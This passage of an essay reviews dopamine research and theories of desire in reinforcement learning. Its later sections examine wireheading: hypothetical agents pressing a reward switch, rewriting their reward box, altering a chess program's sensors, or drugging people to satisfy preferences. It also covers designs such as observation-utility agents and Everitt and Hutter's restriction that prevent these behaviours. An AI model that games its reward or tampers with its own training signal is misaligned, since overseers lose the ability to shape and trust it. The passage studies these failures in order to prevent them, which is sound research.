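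In the 1997 model, the value estimate is stored in separate weights, and dopamine neurons broadcast the error to whichever brain areas hold those weights. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, review which areas these might be. Researchers have often linked the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that receives much of the brain's dopamine, to values stored from past experience. They have linked prefrontal areas, especially the orbitofrontal cortex behind the eyes, to values the brain works out from a model of the situation. Evidence also suggests that separate parts of the striatum handle errors about situations and errors about actions, roughly like a critic and an actor, but the errors about actions looked more like errors in Q-values than updates to an actor.

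Neuroeconomists look for value more directly. As Haas explains in a guide for philosophers, they infer how much a person values each option from that person's choices, then search for brain signals that match those values. A match does not show that the information in the signal affects choices, just as a successful probe of a neural network does not show that the network uses the decoded information.

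### Adding an error by hand

Recordings show that dopamine neurons fire when, according to the theory, an error occurs, but they don't show that the firing causes learning. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether it does using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on through an implanted fibre.

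They used an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a sound means sugar, and a flashing light then accompanies the sound, the rat learns little about the light, even though sugar follows it every time. Prediction errors explain why. If the rat's estimate is the sum of a weight for the sound, which is already 1, and a weight for the light, which is 0, then a sugar reward of 1 produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and neither weight changes. If a laser adds 0.4 to the error, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the light's weight to 0.2, and the rat should begin to respond to the light alone.

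The rats first spent 14 or 15 sessions learning that they could get sugar water by entering a port during a 30-second sound. For the next four days, a flashing light came on with the sound. In the main group, one second of laser pulses, at 20 per second, activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area each time the sugar arrived. One control group received the same pulses but lacked the gene that made the neurons sensitive to them. Another had the gene but received the pulses between trials.

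A day later, the researchers presented the flashing light without sugar or laser. On the first trial, the main group spent more time in the port than the rats without the gene (p = 0.005) or the rats stimulated between trials (p < 0.001). Over all three test trials, the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), perhaps because the rats were already learning that sugar no longer followed the light.

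In further experiments, the researchers replaced the sugar with plain water or nothing, which should produce a negative prediction error and make rats lose interest in the sound. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons at the time the sugar was due, the rats kept coming to the port more than control rats did, though less than before. Some of the difference remained a day later without the laser.

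The delay makes this strong evidence for teaching, because dopamine that only energised the rats would have had no effect a day after the laser was off. Steinberg and colleagues also checked whether the laser made the sugar more attractive. Rats that drank one flavour of sugar water with stimulation and another without it did not come to prefer the flavour paired with stimulation.

However, the experiment does not show what the rats learned. They may have learned to expect sugar when the light flashed, or the light may have become attractive in its own right. Time spent in the port cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because a rat goes there only if it both expects sugar and wants it.

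Rats and mice will also work for the stimulation itself. In experiments reviewed in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, some mice kept pressing a lever for it even when they also got a foot shock. They may have wanted the stimulation, or each burst of dopamine may have strengthened whatever the mouse had just done, as reward does in Turner's account, so that pressing became a very strong habit.

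### Wanting without liking or predicting

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine gives rewards and their cues "incentive salience", which makes them attract attention and effort. They call this "wanting", and use the quotation marks because it need not involve any considered wish. They also argued, from a review of earlier work and a new study of animals with depleted dopamine, that dopamine is responsible for neither the pleasure of rewards nor learning about them.

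*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists the usual behavioural signs that a cue has incentive salience. An animal approaches the cue, works to make it appear even if no reward follows, and tries harder to get the reward when the cue is present.

Berridge and Aldridge express the idea using four kinds of utility. Decision utility is how strongly something attracts a choice, and predicted utility is how good the chooser expects it to be. The other two are how good it turns out to be and how good the chooser later remembers it being. An addict may choose a drug without expecting to enjoy it, but in a greedy agent a single Q estimate serves as both predicted utility and decision utility, so the two cannot differ.

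Dayan and Berridge describe evidence that rats can learn that a cue predicts reward without being drawn to the cue. When the appearance of a lever predicts food in a dish elsewhere, some rats go to the lever and others go to the dish. Both groups have evidently learned that the lever predicts food. But only the rats that approach the lever show a large release of dopamine when it appears, and drugs that block dopamine affect their behaviour most. If dopamine signalled errors in one shared kind of prediction, rats that had learned the same thing should show similar dopamine responses. A defender of the prediction-error account could reply that the rats that go to the dish rely on a different learning system, which Dayan and Berridge consider possible.

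Other experiments come closer to the run-time test. Raising dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, makes animals work harder in response to a familiar cue. They have had no new experience of what the cue leads to, so the extra effort cannot come from a better prediction. If dopamine were only a teaching signal, raising it should not have this effect.

### The salt lever

If wanting is separate from stored value, an animal might suddenly want something it has only ever found unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. Each time one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was three times as salty as the sea, and the rats gaped in disgust. They learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves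 against the opposite wall. When a second lever appeared, the rats got sugar water, and they learned to approach and nibble that lever. Nothing followed a third lever, which served as a control.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt shortage. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt, so these rats had never been short of it. The next day, the levers appeared without any salt or sugar water.

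When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached it at once and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, but treated the sugar and control levers as before. None of them had yet tasted salt in their new condition, and pressing achieved nothing, since the lever was not salty and had never produced salt.

More than 80% of the rats also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant. When the rats received the salt water again later that day, it mostly produced the same movements. After several days, once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats lost much of their attraction to the lever, although they had not tasted the strong salt water in the meantime.

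### Why a stored estimate fails

If the squirt of salt counts as a reward of −1 and arrives one step after the lever appears, a TD learner's estimate for the lever is very close to −1 after 50 pairings. The injection changes the learner's body but not this estimate, so the learner retreats when the lever next appears.

If salt brings a reward of 1 during the shortage and the learning rate is 0.5, the first new squirt raises the estimate from −1 to 0 and the second raises it to 0.5. The learner would need two new squirts before its estimate for the lever became positive, whereas the rats were attracted to the lever before they received any.

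Including the body's condition in the state would not give the lever a positive estimate, because nothing in the rats' past would have made it positive. "Lever during a salt shortage" would be a new state, and its estimate would start at 0 or close to the −1 of the most similar state the learner knew.

Dayan had co-written the 1997 paper, and Berridge was the leading critic of the idea that dopamine mainly teaches. In their joint paper, the two conclude that the lever must have brought to mind the taste of salt, not just a record of how bad it had been. The rats then judged that taste by their present needs. Dayan and Berridge call this model-based because it uses knowledge of what follows what, but it need not involve much planning. In the simplest version, which goes back to Pavlov, the cue activates some of the same sensory areas as the thing it predicts.

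The successor representation has the same structure. The prediction that the lever leads to salt stays at 1 while the weight on salt changes from −1 to 1, so their product changes sign without any learning about the lever.

In that method, though, someone has to supply the new weight, or the agent has to learn it from reward. The rats had no memory of salt tasting pleasant. Presumably they inherited a mechanism that makes saltiness attractive when the body lacks sodium. Dayan and Berridge note that rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned when they need salt, so the mechanism may lie deeper in the brain. This fits Byrnes's account of how hunger changes the appeal of a large meal.

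*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* offers a formula for the change, which Robinson and Berridge write as

wanting = r + log κ + γV(s′).

Here r is the value that the animal has learned for the outcome, and κ (kappa) stands for the present state of its body and brain. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value stands. If r is −1, nothing further follows and κ rises to 7.4, the wanting is −1 + 2 = 1. (Multiplying r by κ would only make the lever more repulsive.)

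The same κ would raise the wanting for a sugar lever from 1 to 3, yet the rats' interest in that lever did not increase. Their interest may already have been at its maximum, but it seems more likely that the change applied only to salt. In that case, the brain must know which lever means salt, and r alone does not contain that information. Dayan and Berridge therefore treat the formula as a description of the result, not an account of how the brain produces it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* instead makes the utility of salt depend on the body's sodium level. This gives the right sign, but the animal still has to connect the lever with salt.

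So the rats' attraction to the lever reversed while their belief about what it led to stayed the same, which means a single stored number could not have represented both.

### Animals that do follow stored values

Brains also seem to use stored estimates. In a 1952 experiment that Dayan and Berridge discuss, rats learned the way to water in a maze while thirsty. When the experimenter made them hungry instead, they kept going to the water and ignored the food, as a Q-learner would, until they had eaten the food while hungry.

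Rats make this mistake with salt too. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier reports that rats with a new need for salt had to taste it again before they would perform actions that used to produce it. They suggest that the attraction changes instantly only if there is a distinctive cue to attach it to. Dayan and Berridge also consider another possible explanation, that the rats can work out that salt is now good but are unsure of it, so they follow an old habit until tasting salt removes the doubt.

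It is also unclear whether dopamine caused the attraction to the salt lever. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. When rats that needed salt saw the lever, their Fos levels were more than 450% higher in the ventral tegmental area and 1,700% higher in part of the nucleus accumbens than those of rats in a normal state. This shows which areas were active, but not that dopamine made the rats approach the lever.

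*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons responded differently to salt depending on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. That experiment tested appetite for salt, not attraction to a cue, so it doesn't directly contradict Robinson and Berridge. Still, the salt lever result is better evidence about wanting than about dopamine.

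### Proposals that dopamine does both

Schultz and colleagues already suggested in 1997 that the TD error carried by dopamine could influence the current choice as well as correct predictions. They simulated a creature that had learned how much reward to expect from blocks of three colours. If it looks from a spot with an estimated value of 0.2 to one with an estimated value of 0.7, its error signal rises by 0.5, and it can use that rise to decide to go there. A similar rule, under which an animal continues an action while the error is positive and otherwise picks a new one at random, accounted for how bees forage among flowers. Editing the value estimate for a spot would change where such a creature goes next, without any further training.

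Another proposal is that short bursts of dopamine drive learning, while its slowly changing background level sets how vigorously an animal acts. The background level would reflect the average rate of reward, which determines how much reward an animal loses by being idle. Ten idle seconds lose it a sixth of a reward if rewards come once a minute and a whole reward if they come six times a minute, so it gains more by moving faster when rewards are frequent.

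Hamid and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic dopamine signals the value of work*, argued against this division. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rats making choices for reward and found that its level tracked discounted future reward from second to second, as a value function does. Artificially changing dopamine immediately altered the rats' willingness to work and reinforced the choice they had just made. On this account, dopamine carries the value estimate, and sudden jumps in its level serve as error signals for learning. That would make it the clearest biological case of a value estimate that motivates an animal to act.

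Whether dopamine carries value or error depends partly on how to interpret "ramps". Dudhabhate and Costa recount that in 2013 researchers found dopamine release climbing steadily as animals approached a reward they fully expected. An accurate value estimate also climbs, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it might go from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 over the last steps. The TD errors between those steps are 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 and 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so the error should stay at zero.

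But the error also climbs if the brain's estimate rises more steeply than discounting requires. If the estimates are 0.5, 0.7 and 1, the errors are 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13 and 0.9 × 1 − 0.7 = 0.2. Dudhabhate and Costa regard this as a simple adjustment to the standard model. This adjustment requires a reason why learning does not remove the errors, such as a limit on how the brain represents distance. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, link the ramps to the timescales of the animal's surroundings. The dispute was still open in 2026, and a ramp alone is not good evidence that dopamine carries value.

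### Errors about things other than reward

Other experiments fit the view that dopamine teaches but cast doubt on whether it teaches only about reward. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, animals first learned, without any reward, that cue A led to cue B and cue C led to cue D. Then reward followed B but not D. Dopamine neurons afterwards responded more strongly to A than to C, although reward had never followed A.

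A simple TD learner would not show this difference. When A led to B, B was still worth 0, so the estimate for A stayed at 0, and A did not appear again while B gained value. The neurons must have been responding to a value that the brain inferred by combining two things it had learned separately, that A leads to B and that B has value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports that silencing part of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted both the dopamine response to such a cue and the animals' behaviour towards it. So the error signal apparently uses values computed elsewhere, some of them from a model.

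Dopamine also helps animals learn about events that have no value to them. Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, found that brief changes in dopamine were both necessary and sufficient for learning links between neutral events. The 2025 study likewise concluded that dopamine is critical to learning about events without reward.

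*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes another kind of dopamine error signal in mice. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum signalled how unexpected a movement was, regardless of reward, and strengthened the tendency to repeat the same action after the same sound. This signal alone could not teach the mice to seek reward, but it helped to make responses they had learned through reward persist.

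These results suggest that brains, like the robots that learned general value functions, use prediction errors for many signals besides reward. The results count against the view that dopamine purely measures reward, but support the view that it drives learning.

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* challenges the TD account more radically, proposing that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it, instead of forward from a cue to what will follow. For example, if 200 tones sound, 20 of them precede food, and food never comes without a tone, then the chance of food after a tone is 10%, but the chance that a tone preceded the food is 100%. The paper reports eight tests in which dopamine release contradicted the TD account and agreed with the paper's own algorithm.

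Others keep the prediction error but change the predictions. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* describes mice choosing between two options, where the better option changed at random times. The models that best matched both dopamine and choices calculated errors from the mouse's probable beliefs about which option was better. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine mostly fits a simple TD model in tasks the model can solve, and departs from it in others. The model may therefore have fit the 1997 data well partly because the task was simple.

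### What carries over to artificial critics

In a language model trained with PPO, the TD error only adjusts parameters. Dopamine, by contrast, reaches circuits that select and energise current actions as well as circuits that learn. If it motivates an animal, it does so through those connections, not because it resembles a TD error. An engineer could add a similar connection to a robot, for instance by making it move faster whenever its TD error was positive. This favours the view that a signal's role depends on how it reaches action, and it means that evidence of dopamine's motivating effects cannot simply be transferred to a critic that has no such connections. (On Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to reward-based learning, the teaching role would matter more.)

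The evidence about neutral events also makes dopamine weaker support for Haas's conclusion that minds evaluate, because a dopamine signal may reflect only an error in predicting whether one neutral cue will follow another.

The salt lever is a problem for Herd's proposal that human values are almost exactly critic values. A DQN agent in the rats' place would keep avoiding the lever. So would MuZero, even though it plans, because its model predicts the reward that followed the lever in the past, not the taste of salt. To behave as the rats did, an agent would need to predict the salt itself and have a preset rule for how much salt is worth in each state of its body. Current critics generally have neither. The thirsty rats that ignored food once they were hungry fit Herd's proposal much better, so it may describe human habits more accurately than desires that rise and fall with bodily need.

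## Whether the thing valued is reward itself

If a value estimate is a desire, reward is only one of the things it could be a desire for. In the tone example, the agent might want the reward signal, the 1 that the training process receives. It might want the food, which came just before the 1 on every trial. Or it might want something that the 1 is evidence of, such as nourishment, and want food only as a way of getting it.

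All three occur together on an ordinary trial, but the agent could discover that they can occur separately. Suppose it learns that pressing a switch sends the number 10 to the training process without any food. Or suppose there is no switch, and the agent learns that the food has no nutritional value, though eating it still brings a reward of 1.

| What the agent wants | On learning about the switch | On learning that the food does not nourish |
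|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | Presses it | Keeps eating |
| The food | Ignores it | Keeps eating |
| Nourishment | Ignores it | Loses interest in the food |

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task (eating pizza, for example) to doing the task without getting reward. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward at all, so the definition describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't settle what a value estimate inside the agent is about.

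### Why the candy may get the credit

Byrnes treats value estimates as desires that are updated by reward, and he doubts that they will usually be desires for reward itself. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward other things equal, from a strong one, wanting only reward. He expects at most the weak kind, because food, friendship and many other things will also get credit for the rewards they precede.

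One of his reasons is timing. If learning mainly credits whatever slightly precedes a prediction error, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get credit. In the tone example, the reward for the food raises the estimate for the wait, the state just before it. If the agent then notices the signal, it enters a new state, whose estimate stays at 0 because no reward follows. But if the agent thinks about the signal in advance, that thought comes early enough to get credit.

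His next reason, which he calls "Finders Keepers", covers that case. A child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Years later, the same person learns that certain neural signals also predict those rewards. Byrnes argues that this knowledge does not make the neural signals appealing, because learning stops once the agent predicts the rewards accurately. He links this to blocking, the effect that Steinberg and colleagues used in their experiment on rats.

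Suppose candy brings a reward of 1, the agent's estimate is the sum of the weights on the concepts it has in mind, and the learning rate is 0.5. The credit the signal gets depends on how much the agent had already learned about candy when it first thought of the signal.

| Weight on candy beforehand | Error | Weight on candy afterwards | Weight on the signal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
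| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In each row, the weights now sum to 1, so the next candy produces no error and the division of credit becomes permanent. An agent that understood its own training from the start would split its desire evenly between candy and the signal, while one that learned about its training late would want only the candy.

The argument depends on the early predictor being accurate. Suppose that only half the candies bring a reward, so the weight on candy hovers around 0.5, and that the agent becomes able to tell beforehand which ones will set off the signal. Each rewarded candy then raises both weights, while each unrewarded one lowers only the weight on candy. Over time, the weight on candy falls towards 0 and the weight on the signal rises towards 1. (If the agent tells the candies apart by colour, the colour could take the credit instead.)

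The argument also does not cover an agent that has already tried the switch. On the first press there is no candy, the estimate is 0 and the reward is 10, so the weight on the signal rises to 5, compared with 1 for candy. *Reward Function Design* describes training as shaping the value function into an approximation of the reward that differs from it in situations unlike those in training. The first press is such a situation, but it then becomes training data.

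Byrnes also suggests that brains may be biased towards crediting simple functions of what the senses detect, such as sweetness, over abstract ideas such as neural signals, though he admits he is confused about how this works. He claims only that a robot controlled with a reward button won't necessarily want to grab the button, and he does not recommend controlling a robot this way. As a further precaution, developers with the right tools could find the concept of the reward signal in the agent's model of the world and fix its desirability at neutral.

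### Judging plans by current standards

Designers could change how an agent judges its plans rather than rely on the order in which it learns things. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey objects that reinforcement learning defines agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, a goal that humans do not share. He instead proposes the observation-utility agent, which uses a utility function to score what it expects to happen.

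Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the difference in *Robust Delegation*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They imagine an agent with a built-in box that issues rewards according to what is going on. A sufficiently capable agent whose goal is a high output from the box will try to take control of it, even if the box punishes tampering. If the agent instead uses the current box to score each plan's expected outcome, the plan to tamper with the box gets a low score.

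Suppose the box currently gives 1 for food and 0 for an empty room. The agent can fetch food, press a switch in an empty room that makes the box output 10, or rewrite the box so that empty rooms score 100.

| Plan | Output the agent predicts | Score from the present box |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch food | 1 | 1 |
| Press the switch | 10 | 0 |
| Rewrite the box | 100 | 0 |

An agent that maximises predicted output rewrites the box, while an observation-utility agent fetches food.

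A planner with a learned value function fits neither category neatly. Byrnes's planner uses its current estimates to score plans, so it resembles the observation-utility agent, but training pushes those estimates towards expected reward. If they generalise well enough to predict that the switch will bring a reward of 10, the planner's current score for pressing it is 10, and it presses. The planner ignores the switch only if its estimates are wrong about the reward from pressing it, so an agent that wants food and not reward has a value function that predicts this reward incorrectly.

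Demski and Garrabrant add that if an agent judges by its current standards, the designer still has to specify those standards. An agent can learn its utility function over time, but if it learns what to value from people, it has to identify people correctly, and it might then change them. For example, if a drug made people want only more of the drug, the easiest way for an agent to satisfy human preferences could be to give it to everyone.

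### Desire as treating something as a reward

Byrnes puts desires in the value function, while Schroeder's theory puts them in the reward function, which leaves the value estimate closer to a belief. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes the version that Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly. In that version, to want something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and something is a reward if it triggers reinforcement learning. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, an inexperienced dancer named Juan steps back in sync with a partner, who smiles. If the smile produces a positive learning signal in Juan's brain, Juan wants the smile or something it signifies, such as approval.

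In the tone example, the food still contributes 1 to the TD error once the agent expects it, but it no longer causes any learning. The desire must therefore consist in that contribution and not in any learning. This fits Schroeder's wording, which requires only that representations of the desired thing contribute to producing the signal. On this theory, the agent also desires the food itself, because the signal is only the means by which food drives learning.

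One attraction of Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is that it separates desires from mere dispositions to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on, and their theory doesn't imply that he does, unlike a theory that equates desire with a disposition to act.

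However, the theory gives strange results for artificial agents. In CoinRun, only reaching the coin triggered a reward, so the theory seems to imply that the agent wants the coin that it runs past. Read strictly, though, the theory implies that the agent wants nothing, because the agent's own representations must drive the learning, and the game's program issues the reward without using any representation inside the network. The exception would be if that program were part of the agent. A frozen agent is another difficulty, because it no longer learns, however purposefully it acts.

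The theory also faces objections when applied to living creatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which traces the theory to earlier work by Fred Dretske, points out that it would allow a creature that could neither move nor feel to want sunny days, as long as the creature could represent them and learn in the right way. Schroeder can reply that the nature of desire is something science discovers, and that it need not match what people associate with the word.

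A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews challenges the book's link between reward and desire. Psychologists call anything that reinforces behaviour a reward, whereas in ordinary speech a reward is something a person wants and has usually worked for. A theory of reinforcement can reveal what desire is, as Schroeder intends, only if these are the same thing. The reviewer also finds the theory's account of hunger implausible. Schroeder holds that the desire for food varies with appetite because it serves an unconscious standing desire for stable levels of blood sugar, salt and so on. A hungry child reaching for a roll would then want it only as a means of keeping those levels stable.

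Pober keeps the idea that desires are states of the reward system but identifies them with expected reward, not the reward received. In one of his examples, Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting the host, and loves them. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, she seems to have wanted them all along, because her brain was already set up to treat them as a reward. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that she had always wanted tastes of that kind and lacked only the belief that frog legs would provide one.

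The choice between the theories matters most for addiction. Suppose an addict's reward system predicts a reward of 10 from a drug that delivers 2. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the 10 as a faulty prediction, so the craving does not come from what the addict wants for its own sake, and the addict is less responsible for acting on it. On Pober's theory, the 10 is the desire. Arpaly and Schroeder could agree with Pober on every fact about how the drug affects the brain and still disagree about which number is the desire.

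### Where an animal's reward comes from

Both theories assume that something already counts as a reward. In a video game, a programmer decides what does. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that nature has no equivalent of the programmer. An animal receives sensations with no score attached, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out the value of each stimulus for itself. They call this "the reward paradox".

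They propose that reward is progress towards a desired state. Hunger, thirst and other needs each have a setpoint, and the animal tracks its overall distance δ from them. The reward for a step is the distance before it minus the distance after it:

R = δ(before) − δ(after).

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water. Its straight-line distance from its goal is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A unit of water would reduce the distance to √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. A unit of food would reduce it to √(2² + 4²) = 4.47, for a reward of only 0.53, so the animal should drink. Once it has all the water it needs, drinking more would take it further from the goal and bring a negative reward.

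Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also form setpoints for money, status or moral worth. For example, a student who decides to become a lawyer then finds each step towards law school rewarding. On this account, the student wants to be a lawyer, and reward is a by-product of measuring progress. They cite a study in which people ran a virtual zoo and earned money according to their number of lions or elephants, whichever was smaller. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice evened out the two numbers, regardless of the total. But both animals were ultimately worth money, so the evidence for separate goals is only preliminary.

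The account does not explain everything that animals do. They keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour. They also acknowledge a circularity. In reinforcement learning, an agent pursues a goal because reaching it should bring reward, but if reward is progress towards a goal, reward cannot explain why anyone adopts that goal. Setpoints for hunger and thirst are presumably innate, but Juechems and Summerfield say they do not know how people arrive at goals such as climbing a mountain.

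### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx argues that the difficulty arises because reward is expected to be both a simple signal that updates estimates and what the agent ultimately tries to achieve. Nativists identify reward with signals that calorie-rich food, sex or bodily harm trigger innately. Such signals are well suited to updating estimates, but if they were the agent's ultimate aim, it could achieve that aim by spending its life pressing a button that triggered them.

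On the goal-based view, which de Font-Reaulx attributes to Juechems and Summerfield, reward is the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired. This view attributes more plausible aims to people, but it leads to a regress, because acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and a learner must already have something to aim at. De Font-Reaulx adds that a sophisticated goal, such as proving a mathematical conjecture, plays a very different role in the mind from a simple signal about calories.

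According to evidentialism, the mind aims at a hidden quantity called basic value and learns from reward signals, which are evidence about that quantity. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal and the target are the same number. The theory also implies that there is strictly no distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means, since every motivational state is an estimate of future basic value.

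The two kinds of learner can respond differently to a tampered signal. If a textbook TD learner with a learning rate of 0.5 presses the switch by accident and receives 10, its estimate for pressing rises from 0 to 5, and a second press raises it to 7.5. The learner cannot discount the 10 as fake, because its estimate is trained only to predict the number it receives.

Suppose an evidentialist learner also moves halfway towards any signal it considers genuine and does not move for one it considers fake. If it is unsure whether a signal is genuine, it averages the two results, weighted by their probabilities.

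| Learner | Estimate for pressing after one press |
|---|---|
| Textbook TD learner | 5 |
| Evidentialist, certain the signal is genuine | 5 |
| Evidentialist, 50% sure the signal is genuine | 2.5 |
| Evidentialist, 1% sure the signal is genuine | 0.05 |

If food is worth 1, the first three learners now prefer the switch. The evidentialist resists only if it thinks the signal has less than a 20% chance of being genuine. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can disregard once they know its source. An evidentialist that understands the switch has no reason to press it even once, because pressing it would only mislead the evidentialist about its target.

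### Evidence taken at face value

An earlier paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), shows formally how much depends on that understanding. It studies an agent that uses reward to learn an unknown utility function. Its running example is a chess program that gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. An ordinary reward maximiser, if intelligent enough, would alter its sensors to report 1 whatever happened on the board. One might expect an agent that treats reward as evidence about which positions are good to leave the sensors alone.

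An agent that treats every reading as accurate can prefer a switch that always sends a 1, even when it thinks food is probably worth more. Suppose it is 90% sure that food is worth 1 and pressing the switch is worth 0, and gives a 10% chance to the reverse. It expects to see a 1 after pressing the switch. Only the unlikely hypothesis allows that reading, so the agent expects to become certain that pressing was worth 1. It therefore expects 1 from the switch and only 0.9 from food, and presses the switch.

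After any reading r, the agent keeps only the hypotheses under which its present situation is worth r, so its expected utility is also r. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the agent values every action exactly as a reward maximiser does.

Their remedy is to restrict the agent's choices. For each action, the agent compares the probability that it will see a given reward with the probability, under its present beliefs, that the outcome is worth that much. If the two differ, the agent may not take the action. The agent gives eating food a 90% chance of producing a reward of 1 and a 90% chance of being worth 1, so it may eat. It is certain that pressing the switch will produce a reward of 1 but gives pressing only a 10% chance of being worth 1, so it may not press. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent with this restriction chooses actions based on its present beliefs about utility instead of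 the reward it expects to see, much as an observation-utility agent does.

The restriction does not stop the agent from learning. Everitt and Hutter liken a legitimate action to looking in the fridge for milk. You learn whether there is milk from what you see, not from deciding to look. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look. Their proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how designers should choose starting beliefs that make the comparison reliable.

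### Signals that mislead every time

Some misleading signals involve no tampering. De Font-Reaulx shows that an evidentialist learner can apply the ordinary TD rule to the signal instead of reward and still converge on the right values, if the signal is correct on average at each step. For example, if an apple with a basic value of 1 produces signals of 0 and 2 equally often, the errors cancel over many apples. The proof assumes that the learner stores a separate estimate for each state.

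But if the signal is wrong in the same direction every time, more experience does not correct the estimates. De Font-Reaulx's example is a mind whose target is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. Suppose cake has a basic value of −1 and a signal of 2, while lentils have a basic value of 1 and a signal of 0. The estimates settle at 2 for cake and 0 for lentils, and the mind keeps preferring cake.

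Such a mind would develop exactly like one whose target was sugar, so what makes healthy eating its target? De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it accurate. He imagines Kurt, whose mind optimises for holiness. One could explain Kurt's psychology completely even if nothing were holy. But if nothing determines which estimates are accurate, it is hard to say that sugar misleads anyone.

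Carruthers offers a more definite standard for pleasure. He takes pleasure to represent adaptive value, which is roughly how much something helps an organism survive and reproduce. An animal that enjoys saccharin is mistaken by that standard, but it is getting what it wants if sweetness itself is what it desires.

The way a mind corrects itself can also be evidence of what it values. Someone who wants a donut less after reading that it has 600 calories has revised an estimate of its value without any new reward signal, which suggests that the estimate was about more than the signal. A textbook TD learner cannot make such a correction, because only reward and its own later estimates change its value function. Calling its reward "evidence" of some further good would not change what the learner does. An agent like Everitt and Hutter's is different because it stores beliefs about what is worth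 having separately from its predictions of reward, and the restriction on its choices works by comparing the two.
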